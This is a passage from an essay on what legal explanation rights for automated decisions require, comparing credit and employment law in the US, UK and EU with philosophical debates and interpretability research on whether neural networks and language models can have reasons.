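The CFPB then changed the regulation itself, but not its notice requirements. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026. The rule narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It also removes *disparate-impact* liability, under which a lender could break the law through a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group and lacked a legitimate rationale.

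That last change affects what an applicant can do with a notice. Suppose the term for months at an address lowers the scores of one racial group more than others. Under the old Regulation B, an applicant could challenge the term on that ground, and the bank would have needed to defend it, perhaps with evidence that people who have recently moved default more often. Such evidence would give a justifying reason for the term, which the notice never contains.

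Under the new text, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people on that basis. The applicant now has to prove something about the motivating reasons of the people who built or used the model. A notice that reads "length of residence" does little to help prove this. The CFPB also dropped a comment warning that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could be challenged because of their effects.

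The rule may not survive. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the statute lacks the language about effects that other anti-discrimination laws contain. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in Washington on 27 May, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs reply that the statute's phrase "on the basis of" is such language and that regulators had accepted these claims for fifty years. They also contend that the CFPB failed to justify the change and that its acting director had no lawful authority to issue the rule.

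The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The losing side will probably appeal. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit on 29 October, brought in a Massachusetts federal court on behalf of the National Urban League and a group of community development organisations. That lawsuit challenges the same three changes. Neither case concerns the adverse action notice. If the plaintiffs win, the bank may again have to justify counting time at an address, but its letter could still give "length of residence" as the reason.

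## What counts as a reason in employment law?

An American lender complies with credit law by naming the items that lowered an applicant's score. Employers often have to account for more, because many disputes over hiring and dismissal depend on what the decision-makers knew and believed at the time. Courts developed most of the rules for these disputes when only people made such decisions, so if any legal notion of a reason is too demanding for a machine-learning model to satisfy, it is probably in employment law.

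### The real reason for a dismissal

Ian Abernethy had been a civil engineer with Mott, Hay and Anderson for 22 years when the firm gave him notice in February 1972. His project was ending, and he had refused to leave head office to work on a scheme for raising the banks of the Thames. The firm told him he was redundant, although it was recruiting engineers of his standing. In the Court of Appeal's *Abernethy v Mott, Hay and Anderson* (1974), Lord Denning said that the partners in truth thought him hard-working but not adaptable, and that they had no place for him. Abernethy argued that the firm was bound by its stated reason, redundancy, and could not rely on another.

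In *Abernethy*, Lord Justice Cairns defined the reason for a dismissal as "a set of facts known to the employer", or beliefs the employer holds, that cause the employer to dismiss the employee. The reason an employer gives at the time is evidence of the real reason, but the employer may knowingly give a different one "out of kindness".

A factor is a reason in Cairns's sense only if the employer knows or believes it. Suppose a payroll error makes an engineer look twice as expensive as he is, and the partners dismiss him to save money. The error is a factor in the dismissal, but the reason is what the partners believed about his cost. A reason in this sense is very close to a motivating reason.

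The belief can be badly mistaken. In *Saunders v Scottish National Camps* (1980), an appeal tribunal upheld the dismissal of a children's camp handyman for being homosexual. It held that a genuine belief, particularly one most employers would share, could be a substantial reason even if expert opinion suggested it had no scientific basis. The decision has since attracted doubt, and such a dismissal would now be unlawful discrimination.

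In a British unfair dismissal case, the tribunal identifies the employer's reason and then asks whether the employer acted reasonably in treating it as sufficient. In *Earl v Slater and Wheeler (Airlyne) Ltd* (1973), Sir John Donaldson imagined an employer who suspects an accountant of stealing, without real grounds, and dismisses him because of that suspicion. The employer acts unreasonably even if the accountant later turns out to be a thief. In the philosophers' sense, the theft was a justifying reason all along, like the ice on Parfit's canal, but British law doesn't let the employer rely on it because the employer didn't know about it. So the legal test of justification also depends on what was in the employer's mind.

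### When someone misleads the decider

Cairns's definition leaves open whose knowledge counts when the employer is a company. Ms Jhuti reported wrongdoing during her trial period at Royal Mail. Her line manager bullied her in response and created a false record of poor performance. The company then appointed someone else to decide whether to dismiss her. Jhuti was on sick leave and unable to put her side. That person had no reason to doubt the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

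British law makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the reason for it is whistleblowing. In the case described in the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), the Court of Appeal considered only the mental processes of the person who decided to dismiss the employee, so it took the reason to be performance. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said that courts generally need to look only at the decision-maker's reason. But if someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants her dismissed for one reason and hides it behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the hidden reason is the reason for the dismissal.

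If the false picture of an employee's performance came from a model's error in analysing her work logs, the exception in *Jhuti* would not apply. That exception requires a person who had a reason and concealed it, and here the error came from a model. The reason for dismissal would be the deciding manager's sincere belief that she performed badly, and the tribunal would then ask whether it was reasonable to trust the model. A manager who adjusted the model's settings to get rid of a whistleblower would be much more like Jhuti's line manager.

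It is harder to say what happens if the software dismisses people by itself. The employer could cite its directors' belief that anyone who misses a target should go, together with a record showing that this worker missed it. But if nobody read the record, it is doubtful whether the employer "knew" that fact. A tribunal could attribute the knowledge to the company anyway, since it must do something similar whenever a company dismisses anyone. If it refused, the employer would probably lose, because British law puts the burden of showing the reason on the employer. So the argument that explanation rights are empty because they entitle people to something that doesn't exist would not apply to dismissal cases, where the absence of a motivating reason would leave the employer unable to defend the claim.

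### Pretext

Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so reasons matter mainly when a worker alleges discrimination. The usual procedure for such claims comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft maker had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He then protested against the company and took part in a plan to block the roads to its plant with cars. When the company later advertised for mechanics, Green applied, and it rejected him, citing the protests.

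Under the procedure, a rejected applicant like Green first shows that he belongs to a protected group, was qualified, and was rejected, and that the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then state a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection. The applicant can answer that this reason is a *pretext*, a false reason that covers up discrimination. Green might have supported that answer by showing that the company had rehired white workers who had taken part in comparable acts against it.

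American courts often say that pretext depends on whether the employer honestly believed its stated reason, however foolish that reason was. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), as in *Jhuti*, the US Supreme Court allowed a claim where biased supervisors had caused an unbiased decision-maker to dismiss an employee.

Suppose a model ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter interviews the top 20. A woman in 57th place sues, and the employer replies that others ranked higher. If the recruiter also interviewed several men from below 57th place, the ranking looks like a pretext. If the recruiter followed the ranking exactly, believing that it picked out the best people, the reply is honest, and even a worthless ranking would not by itself be a pretext.

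The employer might instead tell her that she lacked management experience, because a post hoc explanation of the ranking listed that as the main factor. The recruiter never thought about her experience, so it was not the recruiter's motivating reason. If the explanation is unfaithful to the model, her experience may not have affected the ranking either. The employer would then have given a false reason without anyone lying. A jury that disbelieves an employer's reason is allowed, but not required, to infer discrimination. Part of the justification is that people who give false reasons usually have something to hide. A false reason is much weaker evidence of discrimination when it came from software that approximates another piece of software. Employers would be safer citing the ranking itself, but that would tell the applicant almost nothing.

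Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, still imposes disparate-impact liability, which the CFPB removed from its credit rules. An employer whose model disadvantages a protected group must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must therefore justify the practice, and sincerity is not enough. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued that enforcing this rule contradicts Title VII. But Congress wrote the rule into the statute in 1991, and a memo cannot repeal it. Software vendors may face discrimination claims too. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Workday, which sells human resources software, must defend claims under California law that its tools wrongly screened out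 applicants to other companies.

### The suit over Eightfold's scores

An applicant can hardly allege pretext without knowing that a model ranked them. In January 2026, two job applicants sued in California, in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, to try to get this information through the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Eightfold sells software that scores applicants for employers. The applicants argue that this makes the company a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, and that its assessments are consumer reports.

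If they are right, an employer would need an applicant's permission to obtain such a report, and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could also dispute errors, but they would still not learn the employer's motivating reason. They might not even get a list of factors, since the FCRA's duty to disclose "key factors" applies to credit scores, not to job-fit scores. On 1 October 2026, Mills described the suit as still testing whether AI scoring tools trigger the FCRA's obligations.

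### Drivers against Uber and Ola

Drivers in Europe have had more success with the GDPR. On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases brought by drivers, most of them working in Britain, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Both companies had their relevant European entities in the Netherlands.

Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It argued that the decisions weren't solely automated because its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the human involvement was not much more than symbolic, so Uber owed the drivers an explanation. Ola had to explain, among other things, the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers. The companies' trade secrecy arguments largely failed. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had not fully complied with the order on the deactivations and set the penalty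 at 584,000 euros.

The finding that no human had really decided allowed the drivers' claim to succeed. The companies then had to explain which factors their systems used and how much weight each carried. If the drivers' right had been a right to a decider's motivating reasons, the same finding would have defeated their claim.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's newer Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), goes further for people who find work through an app. It uses several terms for what a platform must disclose. Article 9 requires general information about an automated system's "main parameters", which are factors, and their relative importance. It also requires the "grounds" for decisions such as closing an account or refusing to pay for work.

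Article 11 gives workers the right to an oral or written explanation of any individual decision that an automated system took or supported. They can also talk to a contact person about the "facts, circumstances and reasons having led to the decision". Listing reasons separately from facts suggests that the drafters wanted more than a list of data points. For the most serious decisions, including account closures and refusals of pay, the platform must provide a written statement of the reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a precise and "adequately substantiated" reply within two weeks, which comes close to requiring a justification.

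An account closure can have reasons of this kind because Article 10(5) requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision of "equivalent detriment". If a courier's rating falls and software recommends closing the account, an employee has to decide whether to do so, and can be asked what persuaded them. Since the decision is made by a person, who can have reasons, the drafters did not have to assume that the software had any.

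Article 23 adds a rule resembling *McDonnell Douglas*. Platforms may not dismiss people for using their rights under the directive. If a worker establishes facts that suggest this happened, the platform generally must prove that it acted on other grounds.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers normally have to rely on that national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company. A courier in a country that missed the deadline may therefore have to use the GDPR for now.

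### California and Colorado

California has two sets of rules, and neither applies yet. The first comes from the state's privacy agency and covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*, a business must tell people who ask "the specific reason that the business uses" the technology, along with information about its logic and the outcome. "Reason" here means the business's purpose in using the tool. An employer could truthfully write that it uses a ranking model to save time, but that would not explain why it rejected a particular person. That explanation has to come from the information about the tool's logic, and factors can supply it.

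People can also opt out of some automated decisions, but Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes exceptions for hiring, pay and the allocation of work. A business can use these exceptions only if its tool works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This modest requirement makes the business justify the tool in general, but not the tool's decision about a particular applicant.

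The second set is Senate Bill 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and that the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human must "corroborate" the decision. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), lists personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of suitable evidence.

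This looks like a demand for justifying reasons, but the reviewer may also use the data that produced the system's output. If a faulty scanner recorded a warehouse worker as idle, a reviewer who checks the scanner's log will find that it matches the output. The worker might not discover the error from the notice either. The employer must disclose that it relied primarily on the system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact, but it doesn't have to include the corroborating evidence or any reason for the dismissal. The worker can request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data, which would at least reveal the recorded idle time.

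Colorado's legislature dropped the word "reason" from its AI law. The state's AI Act of 2024 would have required companies to disclose the "principal reason or reasons" for an adverse decision, including how the AI system contributed to it. Its start date was moved from February to June 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, and in May the state replaced it with a narrower law before it took effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

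Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to give rejected job applicants a plain-language description of the decision and "the role the covered ADMT [automated decision-making technology] played" in it. An employer might comply by writing that software scored all applications and that a recruiter read only those with high scores. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also uses the word "role" but requires more.

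The Colorado law still uses the phrase "principal factors" in its definition of meaningful human review. An applicant can ask for this review, and the employer must offer it to the extent "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, must consider primary evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer may therefore know which factors lowered the applicant's score while the applicant does not. The state's attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January 2027, and those rules could narrow the gap between what the reviewer and the applicant know.

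### Sorting the laws

The table gives the least demanding sense of "reason" that seems enough to satisfy each law, with its status in early December 2026.

| Law | What the employer must provide or show | Sense of "reason" | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as applied to Uber and Ola | how the automated system reached its decision | factor | in force |
| California privacy rules | purpose, logic and outcome, on request | factor | from 1 January 2027 |
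| Colorado SB 26-189 | the system's role, and a human review on request | factor, for the reviewer only | from 1 January 2027 |
| US law on intentional discrimination | a nondiscriminatory reason that is not a pretext | motivating reason | in force |
| Platform Work Directive, on closing accounts | a human decision and written reasons | motivating reason | national laws due 2 December 2026 |
| British unfair dismissal law | the real reason, and that acting on it was reasonable | motivating and justifying reasons | in force |
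| Title VII, on disparate impact | job-relatedness and business necessity | justifying reason | in force |
| California SB 947 | human corroboration of the decision | justifying reason | from 1 July 2027 |

Where these laws require a motivating reason, courts look for it in a person or the employing organisation. Philosophers disagree about how an organisation can have reasons, but courts attributed reasons to companies long before employers used software to rank applicants.

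Refusals of pay under the Platform Work Directive are the hardest to classify. A platform must give written reasons for refusing to pay for work, but Article 10(5) doesn't mention pay in its list of decisions that a human must take. A courier could argue that refusing payment is of "equivalent detriment" to restricting an account. If a court agreed, an employee would have to make the decision and could explain why. If it disagreed, software could lawfully refuse the payment, but the platform would still owe the courier written reasons. The only reasons it could honestly give would be factors in the decision, such as a GPS record showing that the courier never reached the address, or the platform's own grounds for withholding pay in such cases.

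## Could a neural network have reasons of its own?

When software refuses to pay a courier, the platform can report the software's motivating reasons only if the software has some. According to the argument for empty rights, no neural network has motivating reasons, because no network has states with intentional content. Philosophers have long disagreed about where such content comes from, and on some of their theories a chatbot is much more likely to have it than a credit-scoring model.

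### Acting for a reason

Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is the usual starting point. Davidson held that someone who acts for a reason favours actions of a certain kind and believes that their action is of that kind. For example, a loan officer may want to avoid loans that will go bad and believe that refusing this applicant avoids one. Both attitudes have content. The belief is about the applicant and can be false, and the desire is about loans.

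Having the attitudes isn't enough. Suppose the officer thinks that a missed payment makes the applicant risky, and also dislikes her accent. If the dislike caused the refusal, the officer had a respectable reason to refuse but didn't refuse for that reason. Davidson argued that the reason someone acted on is the one that caused the action.

Davidson later saw that a want and a belief could cause a movement in the wrong way. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip slips. The want and the belief caused the slip, but he didn't let go for a reason. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right kind of causation, and philosophers still disagree about it.

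In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in a certain sense. She did not think of reasons as inner causes. Someone who knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made them jump can name the cause, but it wasn't their reason for doing it. People who act intentionally normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves.

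If Anscombe is right, a researcher who found contentful states that cause a network's output might have found only a cause, like the face at the window, and not a reason. It would matter more whether anyone could ask the network why, and whether its answer had the authority that an officer's answer normally has. A language model can answer, unlike the loan formula, but the accuracy of what it writes about itself is a separate problem.

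### Searle: the users supply the meaning

John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is the best-known argument that computers understand nothing. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out other characters. The answers read like a native speaker's, but the person doesn't know what they mean. A computer also handles symbols by their form, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

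In 1992 he distinguished three ways of talking about thirst. A person who says "I am thirsty" reports a real mental state, which has *intrinsic* content. Someone who calls a lawn thirsty is speaking figuratively. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but its content is *derived*, because it means this only because French speakers use it that way.

On this view, the applicant's 292 is like the French sentence. A farmer could use the same formula to rank fields, replacing income with rainfall, debt ratio with slope, and months at address with months since ploughing. The arithmetic would be identical, but 292 would be about a field, so whatever makes it about a loan applicant must come from the bank.

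In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024, first published in 2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply by imagining a perverse programmer who privately intends a system's output to mean something very different from what everyone takes it to mean. It is hard to believe that this private intention changes the output's meaning. The example counts against the view that meaning comes from programmers, but it counts less against the view that meaning comes from the bank's settled practice of treating low scores as a sign of risk.

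Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, raise the different objection that much of the content of human thought also comes from outside. Someone called Alex, for example, can think that quarks come in three colours only because she learned the words from other people, who had already given them a meaning. Even her perceptual beliefs get their content from evolution, which shaped her senses to pick out certain things. If getting content from outside disqualifies a network from having beliefs, it seems to disqualify Alex too.

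Cappelen and Dever report Searle's answer, which was that by "intrinsic" he meant the real thing, as opposed to sentences, pictures and so on, rather than "independent of the surroundings". They reply that everything then depends on what "and so on" covers, and that they see no principled way to include networks in it while leaving people out.

This shows that an outside origin alone doesn't disqualify a network. But Alex can draw conclusions from her thought about quarks, doubt it or discover that it was wrong. The loan formula has nothing comparable, which is why the farmer can take it over so easily. A large language model would be much harder to take over, because its use of "debt" fits with its use of "repay", "owe", "bankrupt" and thousands of other words, and a new meaning for one would have to fit all the others. Searle's position is therefore more convincing for scoring networks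 than for language models.

### Dennett: whatever predicts best

Daniel Dennett thought it was a mistake to look for a special ingredient that turns derived content into original content. He described three ways of predicting what something will do. One can use physics, rely on its design, as people do with an alarm clock, or adopt the *intentional stance*. This last method means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Chess players do this when they expect a computer to protect its queen. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

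Suppose someone takes this stance towards the loan formula and says that it wants to avoid bad loans and believes that people with heavy debts are bad risks. They will correctly predict that more debt lowers the score. But they could predict this from the formula itself, and also calculate by exactly how many points.

The intentional stance also makes badly wrong predictions in some cases. If a clerk typed the applicant's income as 3,200 thousand instead of 32 thousand, anyone who wanted to avoid bad loans would suspect a mistake. But the formula would give 300 + 16,000 − 180 + 12 = 16,132, and the applicant would get the loan under the bank's rule. The formula also couldn't take into account that the applicant had only moved across the street.

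A language model that reads the same file is different, because nobody can predict its reply by working through billions of multiplications. But a prediction such as "it will notice the odd income and ask about it" may well turn out right. On Dennett's view, the success of such predictions is the kind of evidence that would show that the model has beliefs, and there is no further question about whether it really has them.

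Many philosophers think the intentional stance can predict a system's behaviour without settling whether the system has reasons. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an astronomically large table. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour very well, but the machine seems to have no thoughts. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chalmers places Dennett among the interpreters who relied on behaviour, and notes that this approach has gradually given way to ones that also look at internal mechanisms.

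Cappelen and Dever object that Dennett's stances make content depend on usefulness, when usefulness should depend on content. On their view, treating people as having beliefs is useful because people have them. Dennett resisted the charge that he was not a realist, since he held that the patterns an interpreter picks out are really there. Even so, his view has an awkward consequence. If an engineer found a quicker way to predict the verdicts of the bank's model, the case for crediting the model with reasons would weaken, even though the model had not changed.

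### SmartCredit: history and use

*Externalism* is the view that what a thought or word is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemistry, XYZ. People there may be just like us on the inside, but their word "water" refers to XYZ because that is the liquid they have always dealt with. Saul Kripke argued similarly that someone who knows almost nothing about Aristotle can still refer to him, because speakers have passed the name down from the people who first used it for him.

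Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to credit scoring in *Making AI Intelligible*. Their example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that labels an applicant called Lucie "high risk". Nothing inside it need resemble a banker's concept of risk. They explain how the label could still mean "high risk" roughly as follows:

1. People attach words to things by using them in contact with examples. Someone who calls some samples "gold" has a word for that metal, even if they can't say what gold is.
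2. People usually do this by intending to name something, but the intention may be only the human way of doing it. More generally, the examples have to shape the later use of the expression.
3. Engineers trained SmartCredit on past borrowers, some of them high risk. Whenever the network gave the wrong output for one of them, the training procedure adjusted its internal numbers.
4. So high-risk borrowers are part of the reason the network now produces the label when it does. This history anchors the label to being high risk, and the network then applies it to Lucie.

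The network may detect risk through some strange pattern in people's purchases, but the label still means risk, not the pattern. Similarly, a child may recognise grandmothers by their grey hair and still mean "grandmother" by the word, so the child is wrong to call a grey-haired aunt a grandmother. If Lucie is a safe borrower whose purchases happen to fit the pattern, "high risk" is false of her. She can dispute the label on that ground, which she could not do if it merely meant "fits the pattern".

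The account leaves several choices open, including which property the training anchors the label to. If loan officers labelled the old files, the label might mean "high risk" or only "the sort of person our officers turned down". The bank in the loan example used repayment records, which seem more objective but cover only the people it lent to, not those it refused. Its score might be about repayment in general, or only about repayment among people who met the bank's earlier rules. The difference matters to the applicant because she may be unlike anyone in the training records.

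A network might also sort people by a property that nobody has a word for. Cappelen and Dever call this *alien content*, and use "gloobish" to name whatever feature an AI system picks out when its red light flashes. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it refused her for being gloobish, but she would learn nothing from this. They think the GDPR's duty to explain is hard to meet while nobody knows whether a system has the same kinds of content as people do.

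*Making AI Intelligible* also considers the objection that SmartCredit's output has no content and is just evidence. Tree rings show how old a tree is without meaning anything, and a forester who reads them forms a belief that the tree never had. The bank could treat SmartCredit's output the same way. Cappelen and Dever reply that there are no reasons without content, so anyone who treats the output as mere evidence has to give up on reasons too.

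This answer will not persuade supporters of the argument for empty rights. The argument already includes the premise that there are no reasons without content, and its supporters are willing to conclude that SmartCredit has no reasons. The objection also explains everything the bank does with the label. According to Mahant's review, *Making AI Intelligible* builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human ones, and makes high-level observations about how to account for this. Someone who doesn't share that impression has less need of the account. Externalism shows that SmartCredit's label could have content despite the strangeness of the network, but not that it must.

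### From a meaningful label to a reason

If the label does mean "high risk", the bank could refuse Lucie a mortgage because she is high risk. But her being high risk is not the network's reason for giving her that label, and the network's reason is what she wants to know if she thinks the label is wrong. A smoke alarm's noise means that there is smoke, but the alarm has no reason for sounding.

An externalist could add that the inputs have content too. The 45 in the loan formula comes from the applicant's actual debts, so perhaps it is about them. One state with content would then cause another, which looks more like Davidson's account. But Davidson also requires a desire. The closest candidate is the goal of predicting repayment, which guided the training. Once training ends, nothing in the formula represents that goal or uses it to choose between outputs.

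It is also doubtful that what the 45 represents affects the result. The formula would subtract 180 points even if the number stood for the slope of a field. Brains raise a similar puzzle, since nerve cells respond to chemistry and not to what a signal is about, but with people there is independent evidence that the content matters. An officer who learns that the 45 belongs to another applicant's file will stop relying on it and look for the right number, whereas the formula subtracts 180 points whether or not the 45 is correct.

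So the network's outputs could have content even if it had no motivating reasons for them. At most, the debt ratio was its reason in the functional sense that Baum and colleagues propose. Cappelen and Dever themselves accept in *Making AI Intelligible* that Lucie could learn what the label means and still have no justification for it.

### A language model that writes the verdict

Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a language model. The model reads the whole file as text and writes that the loan should be refused because the applicant's debts are high for her income. If an officer types that she only moved across the street, it may write that her short time at the address no longer matters. Many of the ways the formula differed from a human decider do not seem to apply to the model.

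Cappelen and Dever argue in *Going Whole Hog* that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic and cognitive agents. They start from an observation that most users would accept in daily life, that the system understands questions and answers them. They then argue that these abilities imply others. Anything that understands English questions knows what the words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that selects actions to reach its goals can reason. If the bank's model really answers the question of whether to lend, it already has most of what Davidson requires.

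They present this as an argument from evidence and don't claim that having a mind consists in conversing well. If we find Jones holding a knife over a corpse, we conclude that he is the murderer, though he could be innocent. The Chinese Room likewise shows only that good answers could mislead us about understanding. To defeat the evidence, a sceptic would have to find a specific feature that minds need and show that language models lack it.

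They also reject the view that the system answers questions but knows nothing. They argue that teachers find out what students know by asking them questions, and that it would be special pleading to refuse the same inference for a machine.

There is some reason to treat the two differently, however. A teacher who discovers that a student memorised the answer sheet stops treating the exam as good evidence of what the student knows. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, which makes them likely to produce what a knowledgeable person would write, whether or not the models know anything. This explanation is incomplete, because models also answer questions that nobody has written about before. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines arguments of this kind and finds that they challenge the boldest claims about the minds of language models but don't rule out every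 such claim.

Emma Borg is a more moderate sceptic. In a 2025 paper that Cappelen and Dever quote, she accepts that language models' outputs are meaningful but denies that the models have original intentionality, her term for content of one's own. She argues that they are not agents and that it may make no sense to say they understand or think. On her view, the bank's model could write a meaningful and even true sentence about the applicant's debts without believing it. The sentence would state a reason for refusing, much as a sentence in a lending textbook does, but the reason would not be the model's own.

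Other sceptics focus on wants. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn suggest that nothing is good or bad for a language model, which raises the question of whether something with no stake in any outcome can want one. Cappelen and Dever reply that ChatGPT has goals, such as answering users' questions helpfully, and that people can thwart them, for example by training it on misinformation. When they asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, whether it had other wants, it listed five, including a want to acknowledge and correct mistakes. The list is poor evidence that Claude has these wants, since a model trained on human writing and rewarded for helpfulness would probably produce a similar list whether or not it had them.

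The bank's model might not need a stake in the outcome to have a reason, though. An employee who doesn't care whether loans go bad can still refuse an applicant because bank policy requires it. If the model has any goal, it may be to follow the bank's instructions, and its motivating reason for the refusal would then be that the instructions require it. The applicant's lawyer would probably be more interested in the bank's reasons for those instructions.

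*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophical theories of meaning build in assumptions about human beings, but criticizes the two philosophers for leaving some of the resulting questions unexplored. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that these disputes stem from deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Better models are therefore unlikely to end them.

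Chalmers tries to avoid much of the dispute. He uses the term *generalized propositional attitudes* for representations and goals that don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70. He proposes a system for *thought logging*, which would list an AI system's attitudes as they arise. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a judgment, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move will win. An extension, *reason logging*, would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it.

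A reason log for the bank's model would be far more informative than a list of inputs. It could show that the model judged the applicant's income to be unstable and that this judgment led to the refusal, even though the file has no field called "unstable income". But nobody can build such a log yet, and Chalmers expects the project to take decades. His notion of an attitude is also deliberately undemanding. If a thermostat has goals, a system can have goals without being able to weigh a consideration or recognize a bad one.

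### Looking inside the model

Researchers can already examine a few internal states. As Chalmers recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to tell which squares held black or white pieces. Because a probe shows only a correlation, they also altered the activity to represent a white piece where there had been a black one. The network then made moves that fit the altered board.

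This kind of experiment bears directly on what a network's states represent. Chalmers notes that most theories tie this to the information a state carries, to how the system uses the state, or to both. The probes show that the Othello states carry information about the board, and the alterations show that the network uses it. Studies that rely on use alone have given weaker results. In one, researchers retrained a middle layer of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, which a person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably have done.

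Later work has found intermediate steps in language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features connected with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", although the question didn't mention Texas. When the researchers replaced these features with ones connected with California, the answer became "Sacramento". The model had apparently worked out which state was meant and used the result. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

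Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) studied something closer to a loan decision in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models decide which job applicants to interview. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent in favour of Black and female candidates. They then found patterns of internal activity that tracked race and gender. Neutralising these patterns while the models ran usually reduced the difference to below 1 percent.

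So a state that tracks race helped to cause some of the verdicts, but this doesn't show that race was the model's reason for them. The state might work like the officer's dislike of an accent, which can influence a decision without the officer treating the accent as a consideration. Chalmers distinguishes between a system believing that members of some group are often denied loans and having this as a goal. The methods he reviews are much better at finding belief-like states than goals, so half of Davidson's account remains untested.

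In one respect this evidence is better than any available about people. Researchers can come close to removing a single influence from a model, leaving everything else in place and running it again, which nobody can do with an officer's dislike of an accent. They can therefore test directly whether that influence caused the decision, as Davidson's "because" requires.

Cappelen and Dever believe that language models have beliefs, but they doubt that such research shows it. When researchers find a unit in an image classifier that responds most strongly to a certain arrangement of pixels, they may say that it represents dogs' snouts, but they are the ones who see a snout in the pixels. Similarly, if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever someone thought about Aristotle, that would not show that the person was thinking about Argentina.

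This is a good objection to labels that rest only on how a pattern looks. It is weaker against the Othello and Dallas experiments, where the researchers correctly predicted how the behaviour would change. As Cappelen and Dever insist, the researchers still need a theory of content to get from these results to a claim about representation. But information-based and use-based theories both support the claim that the Othello network represents the board. Anyone who still denies this must require something more for representation, as Searle does.

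### Which premise each position denies

The argument that a legal right to explanation is empty has three premises. The first is about law, and holds that a right to an explanation is a right to reasons. The other two are that only something with contentful states can have reasons, and that neural networks have no such states.

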